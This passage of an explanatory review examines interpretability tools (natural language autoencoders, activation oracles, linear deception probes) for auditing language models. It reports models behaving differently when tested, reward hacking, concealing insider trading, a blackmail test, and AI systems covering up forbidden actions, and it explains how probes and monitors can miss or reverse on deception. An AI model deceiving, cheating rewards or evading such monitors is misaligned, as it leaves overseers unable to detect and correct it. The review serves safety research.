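An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the Russian case, needs no question. One model turns an activation *h* into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

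$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2\big]$$

where *V* writes the description and *R* reconstructs the activation. The reconstructions in their study captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

These tools are not limited to features that lie along directions, so in principle they can read information that a linear probe misses. They also raise the problem of powerful probes in a more serious form, because a language model can guess a plausible description from a few hints. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several controls:

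- **Rewording:** If the two models had developed a private code, changing the wording should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly.
- **Deleting claims:** They checked factual claims in the descriptions against the text that the target model was reading. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.
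- **Editing claims:** Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions to activations and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect.
- **Changing the situation:** Descriptions mentioned a test more often when the model was taking one. They also mentioned it more when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to mention it less when they made test prompts more realistic.

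The editing test is the best evidence that a description can capture something the model uses. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making a particular word more likely. But the test covered only one artificial situation, and the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt. Together, the controls show that descriptions contain information about the activation, but not that every sentence in a description does. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable.

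Activation oracles require similar caution. Rewording a question could change scores by about 10% for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. When one oracle was asked about an answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, its output was a fabricated, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer, a hint that a natural language autoencoder doesn't receive.

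Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the audit of Marks and colleagues' model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, but SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it.

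The part that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the study. It might have named the study using that information instead of the activation. Researchers could check by giving it activations from the unaltered model on the same prompts. If it still named the study, the description would be evidence that the altered model's weights contained information about the study, but not that the model was using that information when it answered.

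The same audit shows how an all-clear could be wrong. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed its knowledge of reward models. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed individual biases, but not the knowledge that connected them. An auditor who examined only the later layer would have missed the objective.

Descriptions can also miss something the model writes openly. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, Opus's own text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens (words or word pieces) from answers of several thousand, and even descriptions taken next to those mentions did not reflect them. Describing every position would take a lot of computation, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

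### What 60 successes would show

Suppose a tool finds the planted behaviour in all 60 models in a test. The tool could still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses a proportion *m* of cases, the chance of no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>60</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

$$m=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

A tool would need 299 successes without a miss to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases.

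The cases must also be independent. If a tool found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, the formula would give a limit of 5.2%. But there are only 14 behaviours, each used in four models, and a tool that detects flattery in one model may well detect it in the other three. If success depended entirely on the behaviour, the test would contain only 14 independent cases, and the limit would be 19%.

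These limits apply only to cases like those tested. If all 60 cases come from one training method, the calculation gives no limit for behaviours that arise in another way, even if researchers add more cases from that method.

### Planted and unplanned behaviours

Planting a behaviour can make it unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow topic and found that simple tools could identify the topic from the change in activations. In related tests, researchers average this change over the first few words of unrelated texts, so they don't need to know what triggers the planted behaviour. Mixing general text into the training data makes the traces harder to read.

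Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and three other tools still varied greatly between training methods.

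One method replaced part of the model's normal training data with examples of the quirk, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour might arise. These models were often harder to interpret than models trained on the quirk afterwards. Models that learned a quirk from another model's answers were generally harder still. A tool's high scores on models trained on a quirk afterwards may therefore overstate how well it would find an unplanned behaviour.

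Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined released models that each used a hidden rule to decide, for example, whether to buy a car. Training had reduced their conversation scores to 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a different method. Larger gains in general ability tended to come with larger gains in how well the rule could be read with the logit lens, a tool that converts a middle layer's activation into predicted words. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also tended to work better on those with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

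Readable traces and damaged abilities can therefore shift a tool's score in opposite directions. Artificial training might make the score too high for one tool and too low for another, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the success rate.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program. The function randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

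One study collected many experiments in which part of a prompt was changed, and asked an AI agent to predict which changes would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the changed part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never stated that one caused the other. When a change did affect behaviour, the descriptions explicitly said so in only 0.6% of cases.

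This result does not establish that the tools fail because the behaviours are unplanned, since the task also changed from discovering an unknown behaviour to predicting what would alter a known one. The researchers excluded tools that intervene on the model because an intervention could come close to running the experiment the agent had to predict. A more direct comparison would give agents the same prediction task for planted and unplanned behaviours. Until someone makes that comparison, success at finding planted objectives is weak evidence that the tools can explain unplanned behaviours.

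### Probes for deception

Auditors who know what they are looking for can train a linear probe to detect it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using examples such as simple statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They considered this promising, but not good enough for a robust defence.

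The test supports the claim that some forms of deception have a linear signal in this model. To conclude that an unflagged response is honest, an auditor must assume that uninstructed deception produces the same signal. But a probe trained on instructed lies might detect the instruction to lie, or the model's representation of playing a part, and neither has to be present when a model deceives someone without being told to.

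Testing whether a probe misses unplanned deception requires examples of real deception, which are hard to label. A false answer can be a mistake, a role the user requested or an attempt to mislead, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Without them, nobody can measure how often a probe misses unplanned deception.

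Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, can be easier to label than a private intention, because an evaluator can often check whether a program solves the assigned problem or merely passes the test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and probes that detect it.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers compared linear probes with SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes trained directly on activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request they hadn't been trained on. A single SAE latent did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of request but were clearly worse on new ones.

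Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of request, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A search limited to its latents could therefore miss harmful intent that a linear probe can detect.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers:

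| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. A reviewer would have to examine about 106 flagged answers to find each deceptive one. For half the alarms to be real, the probe could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 10,500.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than a finding. The absence of an alarm seems more informative, because only about one unflagged answer in 198,000 is deceptive if, as assumed, the probe catches 95% of real deception. If it catches only half, about one unflagged answer in 20,000 is deceptive, but the number of alarms falls only from 10,094 to 10,049, so an auditor who watched only that number would hardly notice the difference.

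### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A probe can also stop working partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They presented Gemma 3 27B with each question followed by both possible answers, so they could compare the probe's readings whatever the model itself would have said. Their summary measure was

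$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where φ is the probe's score, *q<sub>i</sub>* is a question, and *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are its true and false answers. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall. A negative margin means that the probe has the two the wrong way round.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it examples of reversed answers. Within a few turns the margin became negative, and a direction for ethical answers also reversed. The original probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one in ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that still tracked truth when the expected answers changed.

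The improved probe still reversed in some longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. False answers to questions related to the conversation began to score higher than true ones, while answers to general science questions kept roughly the same scores. The reversal occurred even when the researchers replayed a conversation written by another model. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

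The results are consistent with a model that adapts its representations to the role it is playing. They refute the claim that a particular direction separates true from false answers in every context, but not the narrower claim that it does so in an empty conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

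Checking the probe on general questions during a conversation would not have revealed the problem, because its readings on those questions stayed stable. An auditor would need questions with known answers about the current topic, and such questions may not exist for a model's hidden intentions. If a deception probe reversed in the same way, it could clear the deceptive answers and flag the honest ones.

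### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

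Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to explain why.

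Investigating a known incident requires different kinds of evidence from monitoring for unexpressed misalignment. An investigation can succeed with an imperfect tool because researchers can test each proposed cause by changing the prompt or examining the training data. A monitor has to work before anyone knows there is a problem, and whenever it doesn't flag an answer, it implicitly gives that answer a limited all-clear.
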